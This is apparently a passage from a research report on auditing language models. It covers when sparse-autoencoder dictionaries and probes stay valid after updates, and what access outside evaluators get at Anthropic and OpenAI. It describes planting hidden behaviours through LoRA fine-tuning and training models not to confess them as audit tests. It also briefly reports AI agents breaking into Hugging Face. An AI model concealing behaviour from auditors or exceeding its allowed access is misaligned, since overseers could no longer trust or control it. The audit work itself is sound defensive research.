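Evidence from several model families supports reusing a dictionary after a short fine-tune. Galichin and colleagues measured only small losses on chat models, and OpenAI's base-model dictionary still revealed the "toxic persona" latent in fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. Reusing the dictionary unchanged also keeps its latents fixed. However, the old dictionary failed completely for the first version of Gemma 2B.

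The recommendation for long training is the least certain. Gupte and colleagues suggest that a dictionary that gets worse after updates may need to be adapted rather than replaced. But they didn't train any replacements, and on Pythia, single latents remained less useful after adaptation. A team could test this on its own model by training one small new dictionary after a long update and running the same single-latent probes on the new and adapted dictionaries.

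After a new pretraining run, connecting old tools to the new model can work well if the model is compatible. Kim and colleagues repeated their activation bus experiment, leaving out one model at a time and attaching it afterwards. Four of the five models reached a variance explained of 0.967 to 0.981, compared with at least 0.989 when they were included from the start. On the four original models, shared probes did as well as probes fitted to each model separately, with average AUROCs of 0.966 and 0.963 respectively.

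These models were small, though, and had all passed the compatibility screen. Connectors can also lose individual concepts, as happened with the Greek steering vector. The most accurate connector for a labelled dictionary, SharedSAE, takes about as much training as a new dictionary, so $A$ is close to $T$ and the saving falls to the 32 units for labels. SharedSAE is worthwhile for a team that has many carefully checked labels and can still access the old model, but other teams would do better to start again.

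### Checks before relying on an old tool

An auditor should first test how well the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations on the kind of text being audited. An audit of coding agents should use the model's own tool calls and replies, including the markers that separate turns, rather than web pages. The auditor should compare the unchanged dictionary with a briefly adapted copy on the same tokens. If the audit concerns one concept, the auditor should also measure how much of that concept's direction each version recovers.

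The adapted copy needs a representative sample of activations. Random sampling suits this check better than choosing samples for variety. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, random samples gave better reconstruction, although varied samples gave better description scores in 79% of comparisons.

Next, the auditor tests whether the latents' old labels predict when they are active on the new model. The test covers every latent that the audit relies on, plus perhaps 100 random ones. The auditor should run exactly the same test on the old model, because many automatic labels were poor to begin with. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in description scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, so a lower score from a different pipeline would be very little evidence about the update's effect.

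At the Boltz-1 rate, judging 100 latents on both models would cost about 40 dollars. If 10 of the 100 labels fail, the failure rate for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. That estimate is precise enough to decide whether the team needs a larger relabelling effort, but it doesn't show whether any particular label outside the sample would fail.

Finally, the auditor should plant a behaviour that the tool ought to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues' method is a reasonable one to follow. They trained a LoRA adapter for one pass on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary, and then trained the model not to confess. They also trained versions on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, but these were much easier to audit, and the best prompting tool succeeded on them in over 80% of runs. Training on conversations therefore gives a more demanding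 test.

The planted behaviour should be one that nobody used to develop the tool, and the auditor should run the whole audit on the altered model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence but didn't help their AI investigator. The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, and sometimes couldn't tell the evidence from noise or turn it into a hypothesis. Running the same audit on an unaltered copy shows how often the tool raises false alarms.

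Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because planted behaviours tend to be easier to find than real ones. An old tool that misses an obvious planted behaviour isn't worth keeping for that purpose.

### A developer with frequent checkpoints

Developers have good reason to audit models during training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

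With many checkpoints, however, checking becomes the largest part of the work of reuse. For 50 checkpoints and the same illustrative figures as before (with $T=100$), retraining every time would take 8,000 units and reuse would take 1,581, of which 980 would go to checking.

Most checkpoints differ little from the one before, so they don't all need adaptation, relabelling and full checks. Suppose the developer reserves these for five milestones and gives 44 checkpoints an automatic check that takes 2 units. The total falls to $160+44\times2+5\times29=393$. The automatic check would measure reconstruction on a fixed set of texts, rescore stored harmless prompts to reset thresholds, and test the probes on labelled harmful prompts. A sudden change in any of these results would trigger a full check.

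Each checkpoint needs a comparison with the first one as well as with its predecessor, because small losses can add up.

Anthropic's reuse of one snapshot's SAE on other checkpoints is fairly close to this. The last checkpoint before release calls for more caution, and a new SAE is worth training there because people will use that checkpoint and because the new SAE shows how much the old one was missing.

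### An outside auditor with many fine-tunes

Auditing dozens of fine-tunes of one open model is easier in one respect than auditing successive releases. Each fine-tune is one update away from the same starting model, so a dictionary for that model is never more than one update out of date.

AuditBench resembles this situation because its 56 main targets are all fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues used the same SAEs on all of them. They ran 50 general prompts through each target, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and had a language model discard tokens where those latents had no common theme. This SAE method helped little, so the auditor should start with varied prompting, which did best. Comparing each fine-tune's predictions with the original model's, as in Diff Mining, is another easy first step, because fine-tunes normally keep the same tokenizer.

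The dictionary is then a second tool for the models that look suspicious. If a labelled public dictionary exists, the auditor doesn't need to train one and can postpone relabelling until a finding depends on a particular label. Full checks on all 56 models would take $56\times20=1{,}120$ units, compared with 8,960 for 56 new dictionaries. Checking only the suspicious models would take fewer, but then the auditor couldn't treat the absence of suspicious findings from the dictionary as evidence that the other models are safe.

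Planting a test behaviour separately in every fine-tune would be tedious. An auditor could instead try making one test adapter and adding its weights to each fine-tune, the way Sheshadri and colleagues combined two LoRA adapters in one model. The adapters might interfere with each other, so the auditor would first have to confirm that the combined model shows the test behaviour.

### What access outside auditors get

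Anyone can study an open model's weights for as long as they like, but a closed model's developer decides how long an auditor has and what the auditor can examine.

Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them.

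According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), one of those categories is information about model architectures. This could especially affect interpretability work, because its findings often refer to specific layers and activation sizes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers another area, Anthropic has already redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk.

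On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of each group's pilot, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the access.

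| Assessor | Time | Internal access | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic's internal tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Tools and computing for independent tests |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected evaluations and transcripts | Some of its own, with computing paid for by OpenAI |

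METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can sample from its checkpoints. This is the kind of long training for which there is least evidence about whether older interpretability tools still work.

Goodfire has the clearest role in interpretability. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

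The OpenAI pilots give less access than the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

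Short visits change the comparison between reusing, adapting and retraining tools, because time becomes scarcer than computing. A team that spent four of six weeks training and labelling a dictionary would have only two left for the audit. It would do better to arrive with labelled texts, prompts, test behaviours and working code, which it can use on an unfamiliar model from the first day.

The team should also negotiate some permissions in advance. Transluce's published terms mention models, transcripts and written reasoning, but not the weights or activations that all tools for reading internals need. Planting a test behaviour requires permission to fine-tune a copy of the model. Connectors and model diffing require the previous release or its stored activations. A team that expects to return should also ask to keep the tools it builds. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early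 2027, and tools from the first visit would save time only if Transluce can still use them.
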